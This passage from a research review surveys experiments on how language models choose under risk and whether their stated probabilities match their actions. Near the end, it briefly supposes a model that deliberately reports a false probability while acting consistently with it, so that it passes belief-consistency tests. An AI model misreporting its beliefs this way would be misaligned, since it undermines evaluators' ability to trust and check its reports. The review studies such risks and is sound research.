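- Completeness: the agent can compare any two options. The test swapped their order and checked that the answer stayed the same.
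- Transitivity: an agent that prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C.
- Continuity: if a sure $20 lies between $10 and $30, some gamble between $10 and $30 is exactly as good as the $20. As the chance of $30 rises, the agent should switch to the gamble only once.
- Independence: mixing the same third gamble into both options doesn't change which is better.

Thinking models satisfied these requirements more often. The prompts for the continuity and independence tests included an instruction to maximise monetary gain, so passing them partly reflects following that instruction. Consistency is also a weaker standard than maximising expected value, since a person who always avoids risk to the same degree can pass all four tests.

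The stronger evidence that models follow expected value comes from a separate test that gave them no goal. Tak and colleagues offered sure amounts from $10 to $100 against gambles whose expected values were 5% to 15% higher or lower. Qwen3-4B, a small open model, switched sharply from the sure amount to the gamble as the gamble's expected value rose above the sure amount. The prospect theory curves fitted to its choices were almost straight, and it showed little loss aversion. Tak and colleagues conclude that thinking models maximise expected gains by default, though their detailed estimates come mainly from this one model.

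Thinking had moved this model towards the benchmark on standard gambles, but it didn't maximise as consistently on other tasks. It strongly preferred a known 50% chance to an unknown one, as people often do. It also stated lower prices for selling an object than for buying it, the opposite of the usual human pattern.

### Odds shown as past outcomes

People choose differently when they learn the odds from experience than when they read them. Ge and colleagues tested language models for a related difference, which they call the description-history gap. Some of their prompts listed the payoffs from 20 or 100 past draws instead of stating the odds, so the model had to estimate the odds before choosing.

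With histories, all the leading models moved away from expected value and became more like people. The change was small for GPT-5.1 and DeepSeek-R1, larger for Gemini 2.5 Pro, and very large for the conversational models. People moved towards expected value, and so closer to the reasoning models, which probably explains why those models looked more human with histories.

Smaller open reasoning models did less well. Ge and colleagues fitted prospect theory to the choices of Qwen2.5-Math-7B, with a parameter for decisiveness, where a low value means nearly random choice. For gains, this parameter fell from 1,000, the highest value they allowed, to 7 when the model was given histories of outcomes instead of stated odds. The model handled stated odds almost perfectly, so its training didn't carry over well to gambles whose odds it also had to estimate.

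The gap doesn't show whether a model misjudged the odds or judged them well and then chose badly. The histories also vary randomly. The first pair of gambles differs in expected value by only $0.36, but the average of 20 draws from either gamble is typically off by about $10, so even a model that averages both histories perfectly will often choose the gamble with the lower expected value. Many models did come closer to expected value with 100 draws than with 20, which also suggests that prompt length didn't cause the gap.

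### Predicting what people will choose

Three pairs of gambles are a narrow basis for comparing models with people. Liu, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Assume People Are More Rational than We Really Are*, used 9,831 problems from choices13k, a dataset of human choices between gambles. In the main task, models released in 2024 predicted what a person would choose, with or without a chain of thought. The researchers compared these predictions with the option of higher expected value and with the proportion of people who had chosen each option.

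| Model | Correlation with expected value, without → with chain of thought | Correlation with people | Squared error in predicting people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 0.18 → 0.57 | 0.38 → 0.46 | 0.128 → 0.197 |
| Llama 3 70B | 0.34 → 0.80 | 0.53 → 0.62 | 0.114 → 0.163 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 0.41 → 0.93 | 0.60 → 0.64 | 0.137 → 0.160 |
| GPT-4o | 0.28 → 0.94 | 0.48 → 0.61 | 0.199 → 0.164 |

People's choices correlated with expected value at 0.48. With a chain of thought, every model's predictions of those choices correlated with it more strongly, so the models overestimated how rationally people would choose. When Liu and colleagues asked GPT-4o what it would choose itself, its choices correlated with expected value about as strongly as its predictions had, at 0.90. Without a chain of thought, the models' predictions matched neither people's choices nor expected value well, and GPT-4 Turbo's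 predictions suggested that it sometimes ignored the probabilities.

Yet the correlation with people's choices rose too. People favour the option with the higher expected value more often than not, so a model that calculates it will usually identify the more popular option. But it misjudges how divided people are. If 70% of people choose A, predicting that everyone will choose A correctly identifies the favourite but has a squared error of 0.09, compared with only 0.04 for predicting an even split, which identifies no favourite.

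For the three models whose error grew with chain-of-thought, Liu and colleagues averaged many answers without it but took only one answer with it, because repeated answers were all identical in a trial. They ran GPT-4o once in each condition, and its error fell with chain-of-thought. The larger errors therefore largely reflect lost variation in the answers, much like the narrow range that Kamath and colleagues found when reasoning models rated everyday events.

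In a second experiment by Liu and colleagues, language models judged how strongly someone liked a particular sweet from that person's choice between bundles of sweets. People make these judgments almost exactly as a rational model prescribes, so a language model can become more accurate and more like people at the same time. A chain of thought raised GPT-4o's correlation with human judgments from 0.65 to 0.97 and also raised its correlation with the rational model. People also expect others to be closer to risk-neutral than they are, so the models' mistaken predictions about gambles may resemble people's predictions, but Liu and colleagues had no human predictions to test this. When they asked GPT-4o to predict monkeys' choices instead, its answers were closer to what people had chosen.

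When the odds are given, reasoning moves language models towards the normative answer if one option has the higher expected value and the prompt suggests no competing goal. Whether it also makes them less like people depends on the measure. The models become more extreme than people and follow expected value more closely, but they can also become more consistent and better at identifying the option most people prefer. Some researchers who fit models of the decision process to choices go further and claim that reasoning makes language models more human-like.

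### Textbook problems and changes of wording

Models might do well on these gambles because their training text contains the famous ones. The second pair in Ge and colleagues' study closely resembles a problem from Kahneman and Tversky's 1979 paper, which offered an 80% chance of 4,000 or a sure 3,000. The new numbers make it harder to recall an answer, but a model could still recognise the problem. Memorised answers are less likely to explain the results of Tak and colleagues, who generated their gambles from a grid of amounts and probabilities, or of Liu and colleagues, who used thousands of problems. However, all of these results could be explained by models having memorised the standard textbook method of multiplying each payoff by its probability. A model that applies this method reliably will look rational on any gamble whose odds are given.

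Small changes of wording don't explain the difference between reasoning and conversational models, which remained when Ge and colleagues tried three opening phrases on eight models. Larger changes of wording matter much more, and Payne (2025) argues in *An Analysis of AI Decision Under Risk* that they produce the human pattern itself. Payne wrote new stories about business, careers, sport and international crises. Each offered a choice between a sure 0.5 points, a 50% chance of 1 point and a 25% chance of 2 points, all with the same expected value. One version of each story emphasised gains and the other losses.

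Prospect theory predicts more risk-taking in the loss versions. The five models took more risks in the loss versions of the military stories and, most strongly, in a story about a championship game, where they chose the riskiest option 86% of the time when behind and 1% of the time when level. The effect reversed in the career story and was almost absent in the business story. Payne argues that models absorbed human habits of judgment through language, because if they had only memorised the rule that people gamble when they are losing, they would have followed it in every story.

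The championship result has a simpler explanation, which is that the two versions describe different situations. In one, the game is tied with two minutes left, and in the other, the coach's team is 15 points behind. A coach who wants to win should take the certain lead in the tied game, but half a point is worthless to a team trailing by 15. Choosing differently therefore needn't be a framing effect, and expected points are a poor measure of what the coach wants.

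Thinking made no systematic difference in these stories. Payne scored the sure option as 0, the middle one as 1 and the riskiest as 2, then subtracted the average score in the gain version from the average in the loss version. For Claude Sonnet 4, the result in the championship story was 1.80 without thinking and 1.68 with it. In a border dispute, it was 0.64 without thinking and 0.56 with it. This is consistent with the finding that reasoning moves choices towards expected value, because all three options here have the same expected value. In some of the answers Payne quotes, OpenAI's reasoning model o3 calculated all three values correctly, found that they were equal, and chose based on the story.

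When Payne replaced the stories with mathematical notation, GPT-4o and o3 were almost always indifferent between the options. Payne takes this as evidence that the bias comes from the language. However, in the solutions Payne quotes, o3 assumes that value rises in proportion to the outcome. That assumption removes the curve that prospect theory relies on, which guarantees a tie.

In *Rethinking Prospect Theory for LLMs*, Wang, Lin and colleagues (2025) tested whether the theory's equations fit language models. They gave seven models 35 pairs of lotteries from an established experiment, 256 times each, and estimated $\sigma$, $\lambda$ and $\gamma$. For two models, the fit fell below the researchers' minimum standards. They then found which number each model treated as equivalent to phrases such as "highly likely", and replaced the numerical odds with those phrases. The estimates of $\sigma$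 stayed fairly stable for most models, but those of $\lambda$ and $\gamma$ often shifted considerably.

These results conflict with Payne's less than the titles suggest. Both studies found that wording matters, and Payne measured whether choices changed between stories without estimating the theory's parameters. Wang and colleagues' comparison is also inexact. If a model treats two phrases as 90% and 30%, the researchers rescale the numbers to 75% and 25% so that they add up to 100%, but the prompt still contains the original phrases. They had no matched human group, so people's estimates might shift too. They also switched off reasoning in the open models and told the others not to calculate expected values, so their study can't show how stable a reasoning model's choices are when it is free to calculate.

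Fitted parameters can depend heavily on the formula used, even when nothing in the prompt changes. Ge and colleagues fitted two versions of prospect theory to the same human choices. The estimate of $\sigma$ was 0.87 in one version, which is close to risk-neutral, and 0.04 in the other, which is extreme risk aversion. Both versions fitted about equally well. The second includes a loss-aversion parameter, $\lambda$, which cancels when every outcome is a loss, as in the $45 example, so those choices can't be used to separate loss aversion from decisiveness. A fitted parameter is therefore weak evidence that a model decides like humans, or unlike them, unless a different formula gives a similar value.

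Tak and colleagues changed the prompt in a different way, by telling models to act as if they felt an emotion. In people, fear tends to reduce risk-taking and anger to increase it. Qwen3-4B almost never gambled when told to be afraid, however good the odds, but when told to be angry it gambled even if the sure amount was worth more. In one moral problem, a model told to be afraid had to choose between saving one life for certain and a gamble that would save three or five. In its chain of thought, it correctly calculated that the gamble would save 3.5 lives on average, but it returned several times to the instruction to be afraid and chose to save the one life.

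The researchers also induced emotions without mentioning them in the prompt, by adding a vector associated with each emotion to the model's internal activity. Fear induced this way made the model more cautious but still responsive to the odds, which is closer to the human pattern. However, the vectors' effects were smaller and less reliable than those of the prompts.

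## Experiments that measure belief and action separately

Experiments that only ask for probabilities don't test choice, and gambles with stated odds require little inference. To measure both on the same problem, experimenters ask a model for a probability in one prompt and an action in another. Both prompts contain the same evidence, and the action prompt usually also states the loss from each possible mistake. If the experimenters know the correct posterior, they can work out how much of a bad decision comes from the reported belief and how much from choosing an action given that belief.

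In *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) ask for a model's belief and its choice in separate conversations, so that the model can't see the number it gave when it chooses. They note that asking people for a belief can change what they do next, and they want to avoid the same problem in models.

### Splitting regret into two parts

Sun and colleagues start from the expected loss of an action $a$ when an outcome has probability $p$:

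$$L(a,p)=p\,\ell(a,1)+(1-p)\,\ell(a,0)$$

Here $\ell(a,1)$ is the loss from the action if the outcome happens, and $\ell(a,0)$ is the loss if it doesn't. Write $p^*$ for the correct posterior and $\hat p$ for the reported belief. The model takes action $\hat a$, the best action is $a^*$, and $a^{\hat p}$ is the action that would be best if the reported belief were correct. Then

$$R_{\text{total}}=L(\hat a,p^*)-L(a^*,p^*)$$

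$$R_{\text{belief}}=L(a^{\hat p},p^*)-L(a^*,p^*)$$

$$R_{\text{opt}}=L(\hat a,p^*)-L(a^{\hat p},p^*)$$

Total regret is the sum of belief loss, $R_{\text{belief}}$, and the optimization residual, $R_{\text{opt}}$, because the term with $a^{\hat p}$ cancels. Belief loss is the regret of an agent that chooses the best action given the reported belief. The optimization residual is the amount by which the model's actual action raises or lowers that regret.

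Suppose a patient has a 0.3 probability of being ill. Missing the illness has a loss of 1 and needless treatment has a loss of 0.25. Treating has an expected loss of 0.7 × 0.25 = 0.175 and not treating has an expected loss of 0.3, so the model should treat. With these losses, it should treat whenever the probability is above 0.2.

| Reported belief | Action | Belief loss | Optimization residual | Total regret |
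|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | treats | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.30 | doesn't treat | 0 | 0.125 | 0.125 |
| 0.15 | doesn't treat | 0.125 | 0 | 0.125 |
| 0.15 | treats | 0.125 | −0.125 | 0 |
| 0.90 | treats | 0 | 0 | 0 |

When the model reports 0.15 and treats anyway, its errors cancel. Following its report would mean not treating, which would add 0.125 to the expected loss, and the model avoids that increase by treating. Anyone who checked only the decision would miss both errors.

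A model might do this because it acts on a more accurate belief than the one it reports, or because it treats every patient. Testing more cases helps distinguish these explanations, since a model that treats every patient will also treat those whose probability of illness is actually low, and its residuals for those patients will be positive.

The report of 0.90 is far more wrong than the report of 0.15, but its belief loss is zero because it leads to the same treatment as the truth. Belief loss measures the harm a wrong belief would do under particular costs, not how wrong the belief is. Sun and colleagues therefore vary the costs to set nine thresholds for each problem, from 0.1 to 0.9. They also divide each regret by the largest loss a single mistake could cause under those costs, so that problems with high costs don't dominate the average.

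### What reasoning changes

In the benchmark, each past case has up to five features that are on or off, and the chance of a positive outcome depends only on how many are on. For each possible number of features that are on, the table in the prompt has 50 cases, and the share with a positive outcome exactly matches the true probability. The correct answers range from 2% to 98%. Models had to reply in one line with no extra text, so a model with reasoning switched off could not write out its working before answering.

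On problems with zero or one feature, GPT-5.5 at medium reasoning effort had zero regret at every threshold. Gemini 3 Flash, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.6 did equally well at high effort. GPT-5.5 without reasoning had large residuals even on these easy problems. The table shows average regret on harder problems for some of the models, out of a maximum of 1.

| Model and reasoning effort | Belief loss, 3 features | Residual, 3 features | Belief loss, 5 features | Residual, 5 features |
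|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, none | 0.007 | 0.022 | 0.015 | 0.019 |
| GPT-5.5, medium | 0.005 | 0.000 | 0.017 | 0.005 |
| GPT-5.4 Mini, none | 0.009 | 0.051 | 0.014 | 0.043 |
| GPT-5.4 Mini, medium | 0.008 | 0.003 | 0.029 | 0.000 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, minimal | 0.007 | 0.035 | 0.011 | 0.034 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, high | 0.005 | 0.000 | 0.022 | 0.002 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, none | 0.006 | 0.001 | 0.016 | 0.004 |
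| Claude Sonnet 4.6, high | 0.005 | 0.000 | 0.016 | 0.007 |

For models that reason well on the easy problems, belief loss accounts for most of the regret as the problems get harder. Switching reasoning off leaves GPT-5.5's belief loss almost unchanged but makes its residual much larger, so writing a chain of thought mainly helps this model choose actions. But Claude Sonnet 4.6 has almost no residual with or without reasoning, so this isn't true of every model.

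Reasoning roughly doubles the two smaller models' belief loss with five features. I don't think the data support the conclusion that reasoning also damages their inference, or at least they support another explanation just as well.

There are ten ways for two of five features to be active, so only about five of the 50 relevant rows match a new case exactly. The prompt contains no indication that the model may pool all 50. When Sun and colleagues took the frequency among exact matches as the correct answer, GPT-5.4 Mini's belief loss fell to about 0.011 with reasoning and rose to about 0.034 without it. Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite's figures reversed in the same way, to about 0.003 with reasoning and 0.026 without it. With reasoning, these models seem to have looked up the exact matches, which is a defensible way to read the table.

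Inconsistent decisions are another sign that the models have trouble with choice. As the threshold for acting rises, a consistent agent switches from acting to not acting only once. GPT-5.5 at medium effort switched only once in every case. Without reasoning, it did so in 82% to 90% of cases, depending on the number of features, and Qwen 3.6 did so in 45% to 71%. In the remaining cases, no single probability could justify all of the model's decisions, whatever probability the model reported.

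A residual may still arise because the model handles the costs badly or because it acts on a belief that differs from the one it reports. To separate these explanations, Sun and colleagues gave GPT-5.5 its own reported probabilities without the evidence and asked only for the action. At medium effort, its actions agreed with the probabilities every time, compared with 98.4% of the time when it answered in separate conversations. So it can apply the costs, and its small residual probably comes from acting on beliefs slightly different from those it reports.

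When the model answered without reasoning, giving it the probabilities hardly helped. Agreement was 87.7%, compared with 87.0% in separate conversations and 89.9% when the model could see both the evidence and its earlier answer. This suggests that the model did have difficulty with the costs, although Sun and colleagues can't rule out that it only partly accepted the probabilities in the prompt. The model may also have had its own preferences, and the paper cites another study by Yamin's group which found that models tend to fall back on these instead of adopting the user's.

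Sun and colleagues found that reasoning brought GPT-5.5 closer to the Bayesian benchmark. They did not test people on these problems, so their results don't show whether reasoning also brought the model closer to human behavior.

### Training one step without the other

If belief and action were tightly linked, improving one should improve the other. Sun and colleagues tested this by training Qwen3-8B, a small open model, with reinforcement learning, which rewards better answers. They used the table problems, clinical notes from simulated patients, and weather reports for the Denver area. For the weather reports, Qwen estimated the chance of severe hail and decided whether to issue a warning. These reports came from a statistical model designed by experts, so the correct posterior was known exactly. All the prompts allowed brief reasoning.

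They tried four kinds of reward. Belief training rewarded accurate probabilities, using $1-(\hat p-p^*)^2$. Decision training rewarded low total regret and ignored the probabilities. Mixed training used the belief reward on half of the examples and the decision reward on the other half. In sequential training, the model first wrote a probability and was rewarded for its accuracy, then was rewarded for an action that fitted that probability.

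The table gives the changes on the hail task, where negative numbers are improvements. In the last column, the model could see its reported belief when it chose.

| Training | Belief loss | Total regret, separate conversations | Total regret, same conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief | −0.125 | −0.024 | −0.111 |
| Decision | −0.020 | −0.184 | −0.032 |
| Mixed | −0.136 | −0.159 | −0.123 |
| Sequential | −0.136 | −0.008 | −0.122 |

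Belief training made the reported probabilities much better, but most of the benefit disappeared when the model had to decide in a separate conversation. The clearest example is sequential training, which taught the model to act on a number it could see but barely improved its decisions when that number was missing. More of the benefit carried over on the table problems, where belief loss fell by 0.045 and total regret by 0.031. Llama 3.1 8B did worse. After belief training on the hail task, its belief loss fell by 0.053, but its total regret rose by 0.042 even with the report in view.

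Decision training had the opposite effect. The model's warnings improved greatly, but its reported probabilities hardly changed, and its actions agreed with its reports less often. Making it state a probability first removed most of the gain. This is partly because the untrained model already decided better when it could see its report, which left less room for improvement, but the trained model may also have been acting on the poor probability it had just written.

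Sun and colleagues suggest that decision training teaches a shortcut that bypasses belief. The model could instead have formed a better belief that it didn't report, and their measurements can't distinguish these possibilities. On the clinical task, decision training raised the agreement between reports and actions by about 18 percentage points, which fits the shortcut account less well. The model's clinical decisions also improved when the researchers added an option to defer, which it had never seen in training, so it hadn't merely memorised nine thresholds.

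### Testing a belief when nobody states the costs

Outside a laboratory, nobody usually tells a model what each mistake costs, and the correct posterior is often unknown. Yamin and colleagues ask what one can still learn from reports and actions in that situation. They allow the agent to have any preferences and to choose partly at random. Its probabilities of taking each action, $q(x)$, only have to satisfy

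$$q(x)\in\arg\max_{\lambda}\left\{\sum_a\lambda_a\sum_\theta P(\theta\mid x)\,u(a,\theta)-C(\lambda)\right\}$$

The evidence is $x$, the unknown truth is $\theta$, and $u(a,\theta)$ is the value the agent puts on action $a$ when $\theta$ is true. The agent scores each possible set of choice probabilities, $\lambda$, by its expected value minus a strictly convex penalty, $C$. The penalty describes how the agent falls short of perfect choice. With one penalty, the agent usually picks the best action but makes more mistakes when the options are close in value, and with another, it stays near a default policy.

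If such an agent truly holds the belief it reports, two conditions must be met.

The reported probability must be sufficient, meaning that among cases with the same reported probability, the action provides no further information about the truth. This is because in the formula, the evidence affects the action only through the belief, and any remaining variation in the action is chance. Suppose a model reports 0.3 for each of 100 patients, of whom 30 are ill, and treats 40 of them. If 18 of the 40 treated patients are ill and 12 of the 60 untreated patients are, the illness rates are 45% and 20%. The reports are right on average, but they aren't sufficient, because the model's actions carry additional information about which patients are ill.

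The report must also guide action. As the reported probability of illness rises, choices must shift towards actions that are worth relatively more when the patient is ill. For any two reported probabilities $p<p'$,

$$\sum_a q_a(p)\,d_a\le\sum_a q_a(p')\,d_a,\qquad d_a=u(a,1)-u(a,0)$$

Sufficiency alone would be too weak a test, because a model that reports random numbers and takes random actions would pass it. Yamin and colleagues prove that the two conditions together are all that can be tested from outputs without assuming anything about preferences. Any set of reports and actions that meets both conditions could have come from an agent of this type that has a slightly looser penalty and believes what it reports.

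The study tested GPT-5 at minimal and high reasoning effort, DeepSeek-R1 and Llama 4 Scout on four medical problems: structural heart disease, diabetes, fever in children and colic in crying infants. The models gave a probability in one conversation. In another, they answered questions about whether they could make a decision and what they would decide if they had to.

All 16 combinations of model and problem failed the sufficiency test, and correcting the reported probabilities for systematic over- or underestimation didn't change this. To measure how much information the reported probabilities left out, Yamin and colleagues predicted each patient's true condition from the probability alone, and then from the probability and the action together. Adding the action reduced the squared error by an average of 15.2% for Llama 4 Scout and about 5% for DeepSeek-R1. For GPT-5 the reduction was 6.2%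 at minimal effort and 4.9% at high effort.

More reasoning may therefore make the report a slightly better summary of what guides the action, but the evidence is weak. The 95% intervals for the two GPT-5 averages, −1.2% to 13.5% and 1.3% to 8.5%, overlap widely. From minimal to high effort, the reduction fell from 18.4% to 9.9% on heart disease but stayed about the same or rose slightly on the other three problems. A more direct measure of the shared information fell with effort on three problems and rose on diabetes.

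The reported probabilities did better at predicting the models' actions. In nine of the 16 combinations, choices clearly shifted in the right direction as the reported probability rose. Six more were consistent with a weaker version of this condition, and only Llama 4 Scout on fever violated it.

A model can meet these conditions and still give probabilities that are inconsistent with each other. Yamin and colleagues also checked whether the chance of illness in a group matched the weighted average of the chances in its subgroups, asking for each number separately. The models' errors were usually much larger than a statistical baseline's, and models that did well on the action tests weren't reliably better on this one.

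Yamin and colleagues describe an agent that fails the sufficiency test as knowing more than it says, but noise could produce the same result without any concealment. If the report and the action are both noisy readings of one underlying belief, seeing both will always reveal more than seeing the report alone. When they asked GPT-5 the same question repeatedly, its reported probability had a standard deviation of 0.11 at minimal effort and 0.09 at high effort.

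### One belief behind sixteen answers

In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin and Wilder (2026) build this noise into their method. They treat a model's belief about a case as a hidden number, $z$, between 0 and 1, and ask whether that number alone can account for the model's answers to many questions.

The experiments used 500 cases in each of three domains. In the first, models judged from a patient's profile whether to screen the patient for chronic kidney disease. In the second, models read transcripts of Werewolf, a game in which players try to identify which of them is secretly a werewolf. In the third, models read about a social science experiment and predicted which of two conditions would produce the higher average outcome.

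The model answered 16 prompts about each case. In three, it estimated how likely the outcome was, as a number, as a range or in words. In the other 13, it made a decision. One of these was a plain question, such as whether to screen the patient, and the other 12 presented four probability thresholds in three ways. For the 20% threshold, for example, one prompt was an instruction to act if the probability was at least 20%, one was a bet that gained 4 points or lost 1, and one described a missed case as four times as bad as a false alarm. An agent that maximises expected value would make the same decision in all three.

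For each decision prompt $j$, Smolin and Wilder assume that

$$\log\frac{P(a_j=1\mid z)}{1-P(a_j=1\mid z)}=\alpha_j+\beta_j\log\frac{z}{1-z},\qquad \beta_j>0$$

The two parameters determine the belief at which the model is equally likely to act or not, and how sharply its behaviour changes there. If that point is 0.2 and the belief is 0.3, the model acts 63% of the time with $\beta_j=1$ and 94% with $\beta_j=5$. The numerical reports are assumed to vary around the hidden number $z$, which ties $z$ to the probability scale.

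Smolin and Wilder fitted the parameters on one set of cases and tested them on new ones. They estimated $z$ from the three probability answers alone and predicted the 13 decisions, then estimated it from the decisions and predicted the probability answers. They scored the predictions by concordance, the share of pairs of cases that the predictions rank correctly, where guessing gives 0.5. For the most capable of the nine models, concordance was between 0.8 and 0.95, and the predictions accounted for 60% to 90% of the variance in the answers. Less capable models were much harder to predict. They became more likely to act as the inferred belief rose, but the relationship was weak and noisy, while the strongest models came close to acting at a fixed threshold.

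A flexible enough formula can fit almost anything, so the most important tests are those that predict decisions the formula wasn't fitted to. Smolin and Wilder fitted it to two of the three presentations of the thresholds and predicted decisions in the third. They also fitted it to two of the three domains and predicted decisions in the remaining one. Predictions for the most capable models stayed accurate in both tests and in a test that combined them. Adding a second hidden number didn't improve the predictions.

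For the best models, a single reported probability had over 90% as much predictive power above chance as all the other answers combined. Reported probabilities look better here than in Yamin and colleagues' sufficiency tests, but the two studies measure different things. A reported probability can predict a model's other answers very well and still omit a little information about the patient's true condition.

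Smolin and Wilder also ran a sufficiency test and found little leftover information for capable models, under 5% on their measure. But they estimated the hidden belief from all 16 answers, including the decision they were testing, which makes the test easier to pass. All of their prompts asked for reasoning before the answer, so the study can't show whether a chain of thought makes behaviour more coherent. A separate experiment with partly written reasoning did find that the belief shifts with what the model has written.

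### Why another study found inconsistency

Pal, Kitanovski and colleagues (2025) reached a much less favourable conclusion in *Incoherent Beliefs & Inconsistent Actions in Large Language Models*. According to Yamin and colleagues, the study tested whether models bet in the direction their beliefs implied. Sun and colleagues summarise the finding as follows: models don't necessarily act consistently with their probabilities, even when those probabilities are well calibrated (events they call 70% likely happen about 70% of the time).

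Much of the disagreement comes from how each study defines consistency. Suppose a model gives an event a 60% chance and refuses a bet that gains 2 points if the event happens and loses 1 if it doesn't. The bet is worth 0.8 points on average, so the refusal conflicts with the probability the model gave. But if the model always refuses this bet when it puts the chance below 70% and always accepts it above 70%, its choices are perfectly predictable from its belief. Smolin and Wilder's main analysis gives each prompt its own threshold, so it would count this model as coherent.

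Smolin and Wilder found that the less capable models often needed a stronger belief to accept a bet than to make an equivalent decision described in other words. They don't call this irrational, since a risk-averse agent might do the same. People also give contradictory answers when the wording changes, but few would conclude from this that people have no beliefs.

The standard and the choice of models probably both contribute to the conflict. The effect of wording largely disappeared in the strongest models, and GPT-5.6 Terra's thresholds came closest to the ones in its instructions. Pal and colleagues published their study in November 2025, so they can't have tested the newest models in the later work. Sun and colleagues found 98.4% agreement for GPT-5.5 at medium effort, which also suggests that newer reasoning models can pass a strict test, at least on tidy problems with stated costs.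 When Smolin and Wilder applied both standards to the same models, the less capable models' answers were harder to predict and their thresholds were further from the instructed ones.

### What outputs can't settle

All of these methods use only what the model writes. A model that passes such a test has behaved, on the cases tested, as an agent with the reported belief could behave. Yamin and colleagues describe passing as closer to failing to disprove the report than to proving it.

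It is hard, even in principle, to tell a model's beliefs from its preferences using only its outputs. If a model screens older patients more often, it might think they are more likely to be ill, or it might care more about finding illness in older people. Yamin and colleagues rule out the second explanation by assuming that preferences can depend on the action and the illness but not on the patient's other details. Without some such restriction, a preference for whatever the model did would explain any behaviour. Wilder, in *Do LLMs have beliefs*, makes the more general point that strange enough beliefs and preferences can justify any action, so attributing beliefs at all requires a standard of what a rational agent would do.

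Philosophers disagree about whether a "true" belief requires anything more. Smolin and Wilder discuss, without endorsing, the interpretationist view that a system has a belief if treating it as a rational agent with that belief predicts its actions well enough. On that view, their results for the strongest models would be direct evidence of belief. Someone who thinks a belief must also be a particular kind of internal state could accept all their predictions without being convinced that the models have beliefs.

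Deliberate misreporting is a more practical problem. A model could pass both of Yamin and colleagues' conditions by reporting a probability of 0.15 and acting consistently with it, even if its internal estimate were 0.3.

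## An experiment that separates gathering evidence from drawing conclusions

In most of the experiments so far, the researchers chose the evidence and the model only had to interpret it or act on it. Outside the laboratory, people often have to find their own evidence, and a doctor who orders the wrong test can interpret the result correctly and still miss the disease. Guiomar and colleagues built a game in which the player chooses every observation, to measure how much of a poor score comes from choosing poor observations and how much from misusing the results.

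### The game and its players

The player has four buttons, A to D, and each press shows either red or green. One button shows red 90% of the time, and the other three show it 50% of the time. The player gets between 2 and 15 presses and then has to name the 90% button. A correct answer earns 100 points and a wrong one loses 100.

The presses themselves earn nothing, so the only reason to press a button is to learn from it. This is the main difference from "bandit" tasks, which resemble a row of slot machines and are a common way to study exploration. In a bandit task, each press gives both a reward and information, so it is hard to tell which the player wanted.

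Up to three buttons are randomly unavailable in each round, so players eventually have to choose without their favourite. Players who are following the evidence should then press the next most likely button, which players who were only repeating their last press have no reason to prefer.

Fifty people played a graphical version of the game in a one-hour, in-person competition. Forty-six of them finished all 100 of their games, for a total of 4,600. Twenty-eight language models played a text version with matching instructions. Eight were reasoning models that played at both low and high effort, which made 36 conditions with at least 1,400 games each. The other 20 models either wrote a chain of thought of up to 500 tokens or answered in a single token.

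### What a red or a green is worth

A red is 0.9/0.5 = 1.8 times as probable from the biased button as from any other, and a green is 0.1/0.5 = 0.2 times as probable. All four buttons start out equally likely, so the posterior for button $i$ after $r_i$ reds and $g_i$ greens is

$$P(i\mid\text{data})=\frac{1.8^{r_i}\times 0.2^{g_i}}{\sum_j 1.8^{r_j}\times 0.2^{g_j}}$$

The paper's appendix prints a complete game with 15 presses. The weight in this table is the numerator of the formula.

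| Button | Reds | Greens | Weight | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 1 | 1.17 | 0.44 |
| B | 1 | 1 | 0.36 | 0.14 |
| C | 5 | 2 | 0.76 | 0.29 |
| D | 1 | 1 | 0.36 | 0.14 |

C showed the most reds, but it also showed two greens, and each green cancels nearly three reds. A player who subtracts greens from reds gets 3 for C and 2 for A, and answers C. Subtracting works for the 70/30 urns, but it fails here because a green is much stronger evidence than a red.

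A happens to have the higher proportion of reds, 75% against 71%, but comparing proportions isn't a safe shortcut either. It ranks a button with one red in one press above a button with eight reds in nine, although the first has a weight of 1.8 and the second a weight of 22.

Given this record, gpt-oss-20b, a small open model from OpenAI, answered C at low effort and A at high effort. The biased button was A, but even the best possible answer had a 56% chance of being wrong. The probability that A was the biased button had been 80% until the last press, when A showed green.

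### Why the favourite is the best button to press

In this game, pressing whichever available button is currently the most likely works better than spreading presses evenly across the buttons.

Suppose the player has two presses, and the first, on A, shows red. A is now at 37.5%, which is the player's chance of being right by answering A now, and the other buttons are at 20.8% each. Pressing B can't improve that chance, because a green leaves A in front and a red only brings B level with A, so the player may as well answer A either way. Pressing A again raises the expected success rate to 44.2%, because a second red takes A to 52%, while a green drops it to 11% and makes the player switch.

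If the first press on A shows green instead, A's probability falls to 6%, and pressing it again would not help. Pressing any other button raises the expected success rate from 31.3% to 43.8%. An observation helps the player only if it might change the final answer, and in both cases only pressing the most likely button can do that.

For longer games, Guiomar and colleagues worked backwards from the final answer. Let $c$ stand for the reds and greens seen so far on each button. With no presses left, the best expected success rate, $V_0(c)$, is simply the largest posterior. With $h$ presses left, pressing button $a$ is worth

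$$Q_h(c,a)=\rho\,V_{h-1}(c+\text{red on }a)+(1-\rho)\,V_{h-1}(c+\text{green on }a)$$

where $\rho$ is the probability that $a$ shows red. The best player presses the available button with the largest $Q_h$, and $V_h(c)$ is the average of that largest value over the random sets of available buttons. With up to 15 presses there are 490,314 possible combinations of counts, few enough for an ordinary processor to go through in seconds.

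The best possible success rate is 41.7% with two presses and 83.4% with 15, and it averages 67.8% over all lengths. A player achieves the best possible rate at every length by always pressing the most likely available button and then naming the most likely button at the end.

Whether this rule does best depends on the numbers in the game. Guiomar and colleagues tried other versions with three or four buttons, up to nine presses, and different biases and rates of availability. Another policy did better in some of them, mostly where the bias was weaker or more buttons were available, but never by more than 0.23 percentage points.

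*The adaptive nature of confirmation bias* (2026) reaches a related result in a more abstract setting. It compares the aim of minimising the chance of a wrong conclusion with the aim of gaining as much information as possible. Both lead an observer to choose the same evidence, which favours the hypothesis the observer already leans towards. The two aims also lead to the same choice in the two-press example. After a red on A, a second press on A provides 0.13 bits of information on average, compared with 0.09 for a press on B.

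This complicates the comparison between people and models. People often look for evidence about the hypothesis they already favour, which psychologists usually treat as a fault. In the four-button game, that habit is almost exactly the optimal policy, so a person could gather evidence very well without planning. A game in which testing the favoured hypothesis is a poor strategy would better show whether people understand what makes an observation useful.

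### Splitting the score

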